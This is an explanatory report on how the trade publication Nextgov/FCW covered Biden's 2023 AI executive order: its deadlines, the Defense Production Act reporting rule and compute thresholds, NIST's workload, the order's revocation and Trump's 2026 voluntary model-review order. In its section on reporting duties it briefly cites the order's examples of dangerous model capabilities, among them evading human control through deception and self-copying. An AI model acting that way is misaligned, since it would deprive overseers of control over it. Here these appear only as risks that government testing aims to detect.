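# Nextgov/FCW's coverage of Biden's 2023 executive order on artificial intelligence

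## The order, its deadlines and the publication that followed them

Executive Order 14110 was President Joe Biden's main policy on artificial intelligence. He signed it on October 30, 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, a few hours into his second term. The order gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks, many with deadlines, from writing test guidelines for AI models to hiring data scientists. Nextgov/FCW, a trade publication for people who work on federal government technology, covered the order from its signing to its revocation.

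### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the officials who run the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but presidents have done so since George Washington. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, written for the Congressional Research Service (which researches policy for Congress), that a directive has the force of law only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on powers delegated by Congress. According to another Congressional Research Service guide, also titled *Executive Orders*, an order that contradicts a statute generally has no legal effect unless the president can point to an exclusive constitutional authority.

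Biden could therefore instruct federal departments directly, but he needed an existing law to impose duties on private companies. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's full text in the Federal Register, cites the Defense Production Act as the authority for requiring developers to report on their most powerful models. That 1950 law lets the president direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defense. Cloud computing companies would also have to report foreign customers who train large AI models on their machines. This requirement is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over cyberattacks that dates from 2015. The Commerce Department had to propose regulations before the cloud companies had any duty to report.

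The order's definition of "agency" leaves out independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, and Biden only "encouraged" them to take part.

Time also limited the order. The day after the signing, the law firm Holland & Knight (2023) warned clients that the order was open to court challenge, new legislation and repeal by a new president. It expected the White House to try to finish as much as possible before the 2024 election. According to Congressional Research Service passages in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*, a new president can immediately revoke an order or tell agencies to withdraw guidance, but repealing a formal regulation means following set procedures, which can take a long time. So how long the order's effects would last depended heavily on what agencies produced under it and how soon.

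### Eight policy areas and more than 100 tasks

*Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities in eight policy areas: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, bias and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership. Safety and security has 27 requirements involving more than 30 entities, while innovation and competition has 21 requirements involving only 10 entities.

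The order gave agencies very different tasks. The State Department and the Department of Homeland Security had to streamline visas for foreign AI specialists. The Energy Department had to build tools for checking whether AI models could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The White House science office had to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, because AI might make that material easier to misuse. To coordinate this work, Biden set up a White House AI Council with 28 named members besides its chair, most of them cabinet secretaries or senior White House staff.

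Other counts of the agencies involved are much lower. The law firm Akin Gump's *Timeline* (2023) puts the number at "over 20." On signing day MeriTalk, another outlet that covers federal technology, wrote of "no less than seven." All of these are minimums, so they don't strictly contradict each other, and most of the gap probably comes from what each author chose to count. Harris and Jaikaran list supporting agencies as well as the one in charge of each task, and they include White House offices. Counting only the lead agencies would give a far smaller number.

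The number of tasks is just as uncertain, so any reported percentage of the order that agencies finished depends on how the tasks were counted. The order gives one instruction to NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in five lettered parts, and Harris and Jaikaran put all five in a single row. Their tables also leave out work with no explicit product and due date, although a few rows are marked "no date assigned," including the one for a new AI safety board at Homeland Security.

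### The calendar

The order sets its deadlines in days, almost all counted from the day of signing. The main ones are listed below as dates.

| Days after signing | Date | One task due by then |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | November 29, 2023 | The board of a federal technology fund considers giving AI projects priority |
| 45 | December 14, 2023 | The White House convenes a task force on hiring AI talent |
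| 90 | January 28, 2024 | Commerce requires reports from developers of the most powerful models |
| 150 | March 28, 2024 | Treasury publishes a report for financial institutions on AI-specific cybersecurity risks |
| 180 | April 27, 2024 | The Office of Personnel Management writes guidance on generative AI for federal workers |
| 240 | June 26, 2024 | Commerce reports on ways to label and detect AI-generated content |
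| 270 | July 26, 2024 | NIST issues guidelines for testing AI models |
| 365 | October 29, 2024 | The State Department and the US Agency for International Development publish a handbook on AI in global development |

The 90-day deadline fell on a Sunday and the 180-day deadline on a Saturday, so an agency that announced its work on the following Monday was only one or two days late. The 365-day deadline fell one week before the presidential election.

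Some deadlines ran from the completion of an earlier task and so fell much later. Guidance on labeling AI-generated content was due 180 days after Commerce's report on the subject, on December 23, 2024. Instructions to agencies on labeling their own content were due 180 days after that guidance, on June 21, 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order. Agencies also had to review federal data that could help someone build weapons or mount cyberattacks before releasing it. Harris and Jaikaran put the due date for those reviews at January 22, 2025, two days after the revocation. These dates assume that every earlier step finished on time, so any delay would have pushed the later steps further past the change of administration.

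### Nextgov/FCW

A schedule like this suits a trade publication whose readers have to carry out the tasks or sell to those who do. Nextgov/FCW describes its audience as the federal IT community, and its *About* page lists cybersecurity, IT modernization, AI, acquisition and federal policy among its subjects. Its owner, GovExec, publishes news for and about government and sells marketing services. Nextgov/FCW itself takes advertising and runs events. The newsroom is small, with four staff reporters on the masthead in Nextgov's *Contact Us*, including Natalie Alms and Alexandra Kelley.

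Nextgov/FCW combines two formerly separate publications. FCW began in 1987 as a print weekly on the business of federal IT. Nextgov started in 2008, and the two competed until GovExec bought FCW in September 2021. For a while, Nextgov covered emerging technology and FCW covered procurement and policy. In May 2023, five months before Biden signed the order, Konkel, Mazmanian and Schneider (2023) wrote in *Combining FCW and Nextgov* that this split no longer served readers because technology, policy, personnel and procurement now overlapped too much.

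GovExec's other titles include Government Executive, Defense One, Route Fifty and Washington Technology. Washington Technology, which covers the business of government contractors, said in *NextGov, FCW to combine editorial operations* (2023) that it shares resources with its "sibling publications" Nextgov and FCW. One story can run on several sites, sometimes with a different headline or a shorter text, and it is not always clear which newsroom produced it. A phrase in the story is often the best clue. In Washington Technology's *Industry awaits how OMB AI guidance on paper will be implemented* (2025), for example, an industry lobbyist commenting on White House AI guidance "told Nextgov/FCW." If a story has neither such a phrase nor a credit, it is safest to attribute it to the site that ran it.

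### Signing day

That caution applies to the group's story on the signing itself. Defense One ran a longer version and Government Executive a shorter one, both under the headline *Agencies get marching orders as White House issues AI-safety directive*. Neither carries a credit to Nextgov/FCW. The story does show that GovExec's newsrooms approached the order as a list of work for agencies. The line under the headline lists jobs for NIST, the National Science Foundation and Homeland Security. The body mentions companies' duty to share safety test results well down the page, in the middle of a sentence about other things.

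General news outlets instead led with the duties on companies. The lead item in Axios' *AI+* (2023) that day was headlined "Biden's 'aggressive' AI order will make firms share some test data," and the Associated Press report *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) also opened with the order's requirements for industry. Both emphases are fair, because the company duties were the most novel part of the order and the agency tasks made up most of it.

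The agency story relied on a White House fact sheet, which led to some simplifications. The line under the headline says NIST would draft "requirements" for red-teaming, which is structured testing that tries to make an AI system fail or reveal dangerous abilities. In the order, Biden asked NIST for guidelines. The story also quotes the fact sheet's statement that Homeland Security would apply NIST's new testing standards to critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. The order told Homeland Security to use NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework, along with other suitable security guidance, by April 27, 2024, three months before NIST's red-teaming guidelines were due. The story gives no deadlines, which is a real gap in an article about what agencies were ordered to do.

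The Defense One version adds two outside reactions that held up well. Gary Marcus, a neuroscientist and AI entrepreneur who favors stricter regulation, predicted that companies would look for loopholes. He also said that, as he understood the order, companies only had to share the results of their internal tests, however bad those results were. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, praised the order for giving industry a clear direction but pointed out that Biden was asking for things nobody yet knew how to make. The order set deadlines for standards on red-teaming, screening synthetic DNA and detecting AI-generated content, all of which were still open research problems.

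A story with a clear link to Nextgov/FCW followed two days later and survives as Washington Technology's *On the heels of Biden's executive order, agencies get White House directive* (2023). It covers draft rules from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for agencies' own use of AI. The reporter asked Jason Miller, OMB's deputy director for management, questions a federal manager would ask, such as whether the coming election could affect implementation and whether the budget would match the new duties. On the election, Miller said that OMB aimed to finish the rules in early 2024 and was already working with agencies. He said that matching the budget to the duties "is always a balancing act."

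### Revocation

Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal the order, and he did so on his first day in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 Biden orders and memoranda, listing the AI order as item (ggg). It gives no reason specific to AI. Its opening paragraph condemns the previous administration's "radical practices" in general terms, then turns to diversity programs, the border and climate policy. The document also directed two White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders.

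Three days later Trump signed a replacement, which the Federal Register published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new order made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy and called for an action plan within 180 days. Agencies had to identify anything they had done under Biden's order that stood in the way of that aim, then suspend, revise or rescind it. OMB got 60 days to revise its two memos on how agencies use and buy AI. The new order also refers to revoking AI policies, but the January 20 order was the one that ended Biden's, as the White House confirmed in a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House. In the same letter, the White House said that the national emergency over cyberattacks, on which Biden had based the cloud computing duties, remained in effect. Trump has since moved some way back toward oversight. In June 2026 he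 signed an order that gives the government up to 30 days to review advanced models before release, if developers agree, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

GovExec's sites covered the repeal in a short Route Fifty story, *Trump axes Biden’s AI executive order* (2025). Trump's list gave no reasons, so the reporter took them from the 2024 Republican platform, which called Biden's policy dangerous and objected that it forced "radical leftwing ideas" on AI development. The story calls the use of the Defense Production Act to get information from developers one of the order's controversial parts. It then reports that agencies had named chief AI officers and published compliance plans, and that Stanford researchers had found better progress on these governance requirements than under the AI orders of Trump's first term.

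The story ends with an earlier warning to Nextgov/FCW from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor and former Biden White House science official, about OMB's memo on agencies' use of AI. He saw the memo as the guardrails and said, "If it is taken down, we will have no protections at all."

The repeal of Biden's order on January 20, 2025 did not remove the memo. As Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out, the repeal nullified the order but left in place what agencies had done under it. Friedler (2026), a legal history of the two memos, dates OMB's replacement to April 3, 2025, which was ten days after Trump's 60-day deadline. Brookings found the new guidance similar to the old, and Friedler treats both memos as concrete protections for civil rights. Venkatasubramanian was right that a new administration could remove the memo at any time,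 but the gap he feared did not open because OMB under Trump chose to keep much of its content.

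## The reporting requirement for developers of the most powerful models

The order's main requirement for private companies did not outlast Biden's presidency, though much of OMB's memo did. In section 4.2, Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful AI models report to the government on their training plans, security and test results. Commerce collected this information once, through a survey in January 2024. In September 2024 it proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it does not appear to have finished the rule before Trump revoked the order.

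### Who had to report, and what

The requirement applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The order, as published in the Federal Register, defines such a model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and works across many kinds of task. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples include finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, evading human control through deception, and helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A model that meets these criteria is covered even if its developer adds safeguards against misuse.

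A company had to describe any current or planned training of such a model, including how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how it protected them. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The company had to submit the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidelines and describe what it had done to make the model safer.

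NIST's guidelines were not due until July 2024, six months after the reports were supposed to start. In the meantime, companies had to share the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, such as whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain or could copy itself. This wording supports what Gary Marcus said on signing day, since nothing in section 4.2 required a company to run a test or to hold back a model that did badly on one.

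The order separately required companies, individuals and organizations to report the location and total computing power of any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, whether or not they trained models themselves. These clusters are groups of linked machines on which developers train models.

### The thresholds

Developers can't easily know what a model can do before they train it, so the order also set thresholds in computing power, which applied until Commerce wrote its own. A developer had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are basic calculations such as additions or multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order does not explain the difference, but specialized biological models generally need far less computing power than general-purpose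 ones and could still be dangerous.

The reporting requirement covered a computing cluster if its machines were in a single data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and could together, in theory, perform 10^20 operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach that threshold.

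A cluster at the reporting threshold could train a model at the reporting threshold in roughly a month. At its theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, the cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. In practice, chips run below their peak because they spend time waiting for data. At 40% utilization, the same job takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

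A company could still cross the model threshold on a smaller cluster by training for longer. A cluster with a fifth of the speed that triggered reporting would take about 145 days to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilization, and the company would have had to report the model but not the cluster. A cluster at the reporting threshold would reach the 10^23-operation threshold for biological models in 17 minutes at peak speed, or about 42 minutes at 40% utilization.

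### A survey first, then a proposed rule

In January 2024 the White House described the reporting duty as binding, eight months before Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to establish reporting requirements. The government did not need a finished regulation to demand answers, because the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise."

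BIS first used a mandatory survey to collect the information listed in section 4.2. It explained in the Federal Register (2024) that it issued the survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Companies that BIS had not identified did not have to respond, and the survey did not set a schedule for further reports. The DPA bars the government from publishing the answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense, so outsiders cannot tell what BIS learned.

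The proposed rule would have made this an ongoing requirement. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it was training a model above the threshold, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After its last reportable activity, a company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Without such a convention, two companies could report figures for the same training run that differed by a factor of two.

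The requirement would have affected few companies at first. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds, and wrote that the minimum for models was above "all or virtually all models in use." It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each for 15 companies. The initial reports would mostly have covered models that were planned or still in training.

BIS took comments until October 11, 2024, 101 days before Trump's inauguration. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as unfinished, based on a copy from mid-November. No final rule appears to have followed. When Trump revoked the order, he removed the instruction to collect the reports but left in place the DPA and a 2012 executive order that delegates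 DPA powers to Commerce. BIS could therefore still have sent another survey if the new administration had wanted one.

### What Nextgov/FCW reported in September 2024

Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce to propose rule requiring US industry to report on dual-use AI* appeared just before the proposed rule was formally published. It correctly reported the quarterly schedule and the main thresholds for models and clusters. It did not compare those thresholds with the order's, although BIS had proposed some changes.

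| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 | Nextgov/FCW's story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, most models | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Training, mainly biological data | Over 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey | Not mentioned |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20 operations per second |
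| Cluster networking | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second | "Over 300 gigabits" |
| Cluster location | A single data center | No such condition | Not mentioned |

The story's 300-gigabit figure matches the proposed rule but is three times the figure in the order. The story also left out "per second" and described 300 gigabits as the networking power that the machines have "together." The rule sets a minimum speed for the connections between machines, not for their combined capacity. Raising that minimum would exempt clusters with slower connections, but dropping the condition about a single data center could bring in clusters spread over several buildings, so it is unclear whether the proposal was looser or stricter overall.

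Some of the story's other wording is also loose. It calls a computing cluster "a small network of several connected computers," which is hard to reconcile with a threshold of around 100,000 chips. Its opening says Commerce is "asking for details" from companies, while the headline says "requiring." The headline is correct. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls the reporting "mandatory," as does the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024).

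The story also leaves out the January survey, which is a larger omission. Readers could easily conclude that the government was only starting to collect this information ten and a half months after the order. The BIS release mentions the survey in one sentence and calls it a "pilot," so it was easy to miss.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Republicans in Congress argued that Biden had stretched the DPA beyond its purpose. A House oversight subcommittee held a hearing in March 2024 titled "White House Overreach on AI," and policy groups that favor light regulation, such as the R Street Institute, made the same argument. Congress passed the act early in the Korean War so that the president could get weapons and other supplies made. Critics argued that a law for increasing production does not let the president supervise a product on the grounds that it might be dangerous. They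 said Congress should pass a separate law if the government wants to oversee AI. Some added that AI was not a national emergency.

BIS based its reply on the text of the act, which allows the government to collect information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base." The bureau has long run such surveys. In the proposed rule, it argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and satellites already use AI, so the government needs to know which American companies are building capable models and whether those models are reliable and secure enough for defense work. It also argued that the government must prepare for adversaries who might use the same models.

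This reply works well for questions about training plans, computing power and cybersecurity, but less well for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. BIS connected those tests to defense by arguing that the results would show whether the country needed to invest in countermeasures. The proposed rule is also harder to defend as an industry study than the January survey, because the reports would have continued for as long as a company kept training large models. But section 4.2 only required companies to report information. It gave Commerce no power to delay or block a model, so accepting BIS's argument would not have turned the DPA into a general law for regulating AI. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

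### Foreign customers of cloud companies

Commerce had to propose regulations requiring US cloud companies to report only those foreign customers who trained a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. To keep customers from avoiding these reports by buying through resellers, the cloud companies would also have to cut off foreign resellers that did not supply the same reports. A second set of regulations would require resellers to verify their foreign customers' identities, using details such as payment sources and internet addresses.

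The interim threshold for foreign customers was narrower than the one for American developers. It covered only models that needed more than 10^26 operations to train and were trained on a cluster that met the order's speed and networking conditions. A foreign customer who trained more slowly on a smaller cluster would not have met it. Commerce published a proposed rule in late January 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order.

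### The June 2026 order

After 16 months without a federal replacement for the reporting duty, Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026 that asks developers to give the government early access to their models. This is more intrusive than the reporting duty, but developers can refuse. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), which draws on Nextgov/FCW's reporting, attributes the change of approach to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The order gives the government 30 days with each model, down from 90 in an earlier outline seen by Nextgov/FCW. Trump had postponed the signing by about two weeks after companies objected to overregulation.

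The story describes the 30 days as a period of government access before a model's public release. The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for access for "up to" 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure. Those partners get the model before the public does, so the government could see it more than 30 days before its public release.

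The story also names the White House science office, NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) among those building the classified test that decides which models are covered. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA in charge of building it, and gives the science adviser and NIST a consulting role. The NSA's director makes the final decision on each model. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) had already reported in May that the administration seemed to want intelligence agencies to lead the testing, and cited a Washington Post report that those agencies and Commerce disagreed over who should lead it.

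| | 2023 reporting duty | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Statute cited as authority | Defense Production Act | None |
| What the government receives | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model |
| How a model qualifies | Public definition and computing thresholds | Classified test of cyber capabilities |
| Agencies in charge | Commerce | Treasury, NSA and CISA |

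Access has an important advantage over reports because officials can run their own tests instead of relying on whatever the developer chose to measure. But access comes late, whereas the proposed BIS rule would have required developers to report a large training run up to six months before it began. The June order's test also covers only cyber capabilities, while the 2023 duty included biological weapons and self-replication.

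The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights welcomed the testing plan in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, calling a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities a stronger basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. It also noted that the same section rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump could not have required licenses because he cited no statute that would let him do so.

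Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, disputed the word "voluntary." In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he wrote that a company can decline to hand over its model but "can't decline the label." The NSA decides which models are covered, using a test the company cannot see or contest. In 2023, a developer could tell from the published thresholds whether it had to report.

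### How the administration has carried it out

Ten days after the signing, Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. These accounts are consistent if Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones.

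Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. In early July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of Trump, concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and objects mainly to the lack of public rules. There are only two cases, and the June order did not authorize the export controls, which rest on separate legislation. Still, OpenAI's statement shows that a government request was enough to delay a major release. Just Security's point about missing legal authority is also less reassuring than it seems, because Commerce could restrict a model through export law without using the June order.

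The framework was due on Saturday, August 1. The following Monday, an official confirmed that it was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had decided to show it only to participating companies. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites them as saying that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." Officials would keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them.

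Test results may also be kept secret. In June, *CAISI Letter* (2026), published by Senator Budd's office, cited reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's AI testing body, had been told to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. Companies' answers to BIS were confidential too, but anyone could read the thresholds and the topics of its questions.

Nextgov/FCW and its sister sites kept following the program. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) noted that the program excluded open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as new hacking incidents were drawing attention to the risks of autonomous AI. In Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said, "We want access to all the models," but did not name the companies taking part. Without that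 list, outsiders cannot tell how many developers have agreed to the program.

The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On September 29 the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence," and an industry accord. Robles (2026) reported in Nextgov/FCW's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Two weeks later, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the testing framework was still unpublished. Conner listed questions this left open, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments.

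## NIST's tasks and its means to carry them out

Companies were supposed to report the results of red-team tests based on NIST guidelines, which had not been written when Biden signed the order. He assigned them to NIST, along with much of the order's other technical guidance. NIST is a Commerce Department science agency, founded in 1901 and best known for physical standards such as weights and measures, and it has no power to regulate. Early in 2024, Nextgov/FCW asked whether NIST had the staff and money to do all the work Biden had given it. NIST finished most of the guidance on time, but its guidelines on the most dangerous models were still a draft when Trump revoked the order.

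### What NIST had to produce

Most of NIST's tasks were due on July 26, 2024, 270 days after the signing. Two of them extended guidance NIST had already published. One was to write a generative AI companion to its January 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which helps organizations identify and manage the harms an AI system might cause. The other was to add to its Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices for writing code with fewer security flaws. AI models have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. For example, an attacker who tampers with the training data could teach a model to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

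NIST had less existing work to draw on for its other tasks. The order called for guidelines for developers on red-teaming their models, benchmarks for dangerous capabilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and facilities for testing models. NIST also had to write a plan for promoting AI standards abroad.

By April 27, 2024, NIST had to start working with industry on how to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. It was also largely responsible for Commerce's June 26 report on AI-generated content and the guidance that was to follow it. NIST also had to help agencies evaluate differential privacy, a mathematical way to publish information about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about one person in it.

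### How voluntary guidance can matter

Companies are free to ignore all of this guidance. In *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*, Miller (2024) quotes NIST's plan for global standards, according to which organizations will adopt a standard only if they find it "implementable and useful."

The order did allow some of NIST's guidance to gain legal force. The reporting requirement, for example, relied on NIST's red-teaming guidelines. Homeland Security was also to work the AI Risk Management Framework into its safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The White House then had 240 days to coordinate steps toward making those guidelines mandatory, in whole or in part. If Homeland Security finished on time, that period ended on December 23, 2024, four weeks before Trump revoked the order.

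The government could also use its spending to get suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Agencies that fund life-sciences research had to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed a White House screening framework. NIST had to work out technical details for that screening. A supplier could still refuse to screen its orders, but it would lose federally funded customers.

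### "Can NIST get it all done?"

Nextgov/FCW's main story on NIST's workload, *Can NIST get it all done?*, survives on a sister site, Government Executive. It includes comments that one source made to Nextgov/FCW. The story reports that NIST had about 3,400 staff and an annual budget of just over $1.6 billion. For fiscal 2024, NIST had requested roughly the same total as the year before, including a $20 million increase for critical and emerging technologies, of which only $5 million was for AI research. Four senators had separately asked appropriators for $10 million to help launch the AI Safety Institute, NIST's new body for testing AI models.

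Heather West, a cybersecurity and privacy specialist at the law firm Venable, argued that NIST had to write universal definitions in a field that was still changing. She thought it needed more time, money or expertise to do this well, and expected the constraints to "become very clear at some point." Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, said NIST's funding had grown but did not match its new responsibilities. He also pointed to the AI Risk Management Framework as proof that NIST could do good work on little money. According to the story, the Government Accountability Office had found weaknesses in NIST's planning for future staffing needs. NIST's press office declined to answer questions or comment.

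The story's figures support a general worry about NIST's resources more than a specific prediction. The $1.6 billion pays for all of NIST's work, and the story doesn't say how many of the 3,400 employees worked on AI. Neither outside source estimated what the order's tasks would cost. The $5 million was part of a budget request that NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, was already defending in Congress in May 2023, five months before Biden signed the order. The request therefore shows how little new AI money NIST had planned for, but not what NIST thought the order required.

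Axios reported similar doubts around the same time. NIST had a maintenance backlog of nearly $900 million and was charging companies $1,000 to join the AI Safety Institute's research consortium, a fee that some sources saw as a way to offset costs. A technology industry group called the senators' $10 million "inadequate," while Jeanne Shaheen, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for NIST's funding, called it "a reasonable start."

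### What NIST delivered

NIST published four drafts on April 29, 2024, the first working day after the 180-day mark. The Department of Commerce asked for comments by June 2. On July 26, 270 days after the signing, NIST issued final versions of three of them, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. It also released a first draft on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. With it came Dioptra, free software for measuring how well a model withstands attacks.

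| Document | Due | First draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI companion to the risk framework | July 26, 2024 | April 29, 2024 | July 26, 2024 |
| Secure software practices for AI | July 26, 2024 | April 29, 2024 | July 26, 2024 |
| Plan for global AI standards | July 26, 2024 | April 29, 2024 | July 26, 2024 |
| Managing misuse of dual-use foundation models | July 26, 2024 | July 26, 2024 | None by January 2025 |
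| Evaluating differential privacy | October 29, 2024 | December 11, 2023 | None by January 2025 |

The last two entries in the final column come from NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an archived page that still listed both documents as drafts. The same page shows that NIST began work on DNA screening in February 2024, more than two months early, through an agreement with a nonprofit research consortium.

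NIST's work on AI-generated content is harder to assess. Axios listed NIST's report to the White House, due a month earlier, among the milestones announced on July 26. NIST finalized the fourth of its April drafts, a public report on the same subject, on November 20, about a month before the follow-up guidance was due. NIST calls this its "first" guidance report on synthetic content, which suggests that it planned more.

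Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Miller that producing the four drafts on a six-month deadline was "really quite heroic" for an agency so short of money and staff. That is a little generous, because the order allowed nine months for three of them, which NIST published early to collect comments before the deadline. Toner also said the drafts were not meant to be comprehensive, but were valuable because they helped people understand the technology and gave them a shared vocabulary.

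The April draft of the generative AI companion listed 13 risks and more than 400 actions for managing them, while the final version listed 12 risks and just over 200 actions. NIST had less than eight weeks between the end of the comment period and publication, but the cut isn't evidence of rushed work, because a shorter list is easier to use.

The doubts in the Nextgov/FCW story were therefore wrong about most of the schedule but closer to right about the hardest task. The misuse draft was the nearest thing to the guidelines that the reporting requirement depended on, and NIST was still taking comments on it six weeks after the deadline. A lack of money may not have been the main problem, because experts did not yet agree on how to test for these dangers. NIST had also warned, in its plan for global standards, against standards that "get ahead of the underpinning science."

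### The AI Safety Institute in 2024

The AI Safety Institute wrote the misuse draft. The order never mentions the institute, which the Commerce Department created to help carry it out. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) is therefore imprecise in describing the institute as "established under" the order. It also dates the institute's launch to February 2024, when Commerce named its leaders, but NIST was already recruiting members for the institute's consortium on November 2, 2023, three days after the signing. Because the order had not created the institute, revoking the order did not abolish it.

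Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, had helped write the order. At an Amazon Web Services conference in June 2024, she described the institute's work as testing models, writing guidance and building tools. Washington Technology's *Balancing innovation and safety* (2024) quotes her as saying that testing advanced models before release would be "an entirely new U.S. government capacity." The story does not explain what this would cost or how the institute would get the models. It also defines frontier models as those that generate new information for users, which describes generative AI in general, whereas the term normally means the most advanced models available.

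Nextgov/FCW reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute access to major new models for testing before and after release. Unlike the reporting requirement, these agreements were voluntary. A NIST spokesperson told the publication that the agency would not share the agreements because of "commercial sensitivities," so outsiders could not check how much time the institute would have with a model or what would happen if it found a serious problem.

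Basu (2024), in *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, reported that by December 2024 groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of others were lobbying Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent. NIST had about 3,400 employees, the same figure Nextgov/FCW had given early in the year. Basu adds that about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdoctoral researchers also worked there. The Nextgov/FCW story left them out, so it understated how many people NIST could draw on.

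### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Trump's revocation ended the tasks in Biden's order, but NIST also has AI duties under laws that Congress passed in 2020 and 2022. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* lists these duties, which include maintaining standards work and developing a framework for managing AI risks.

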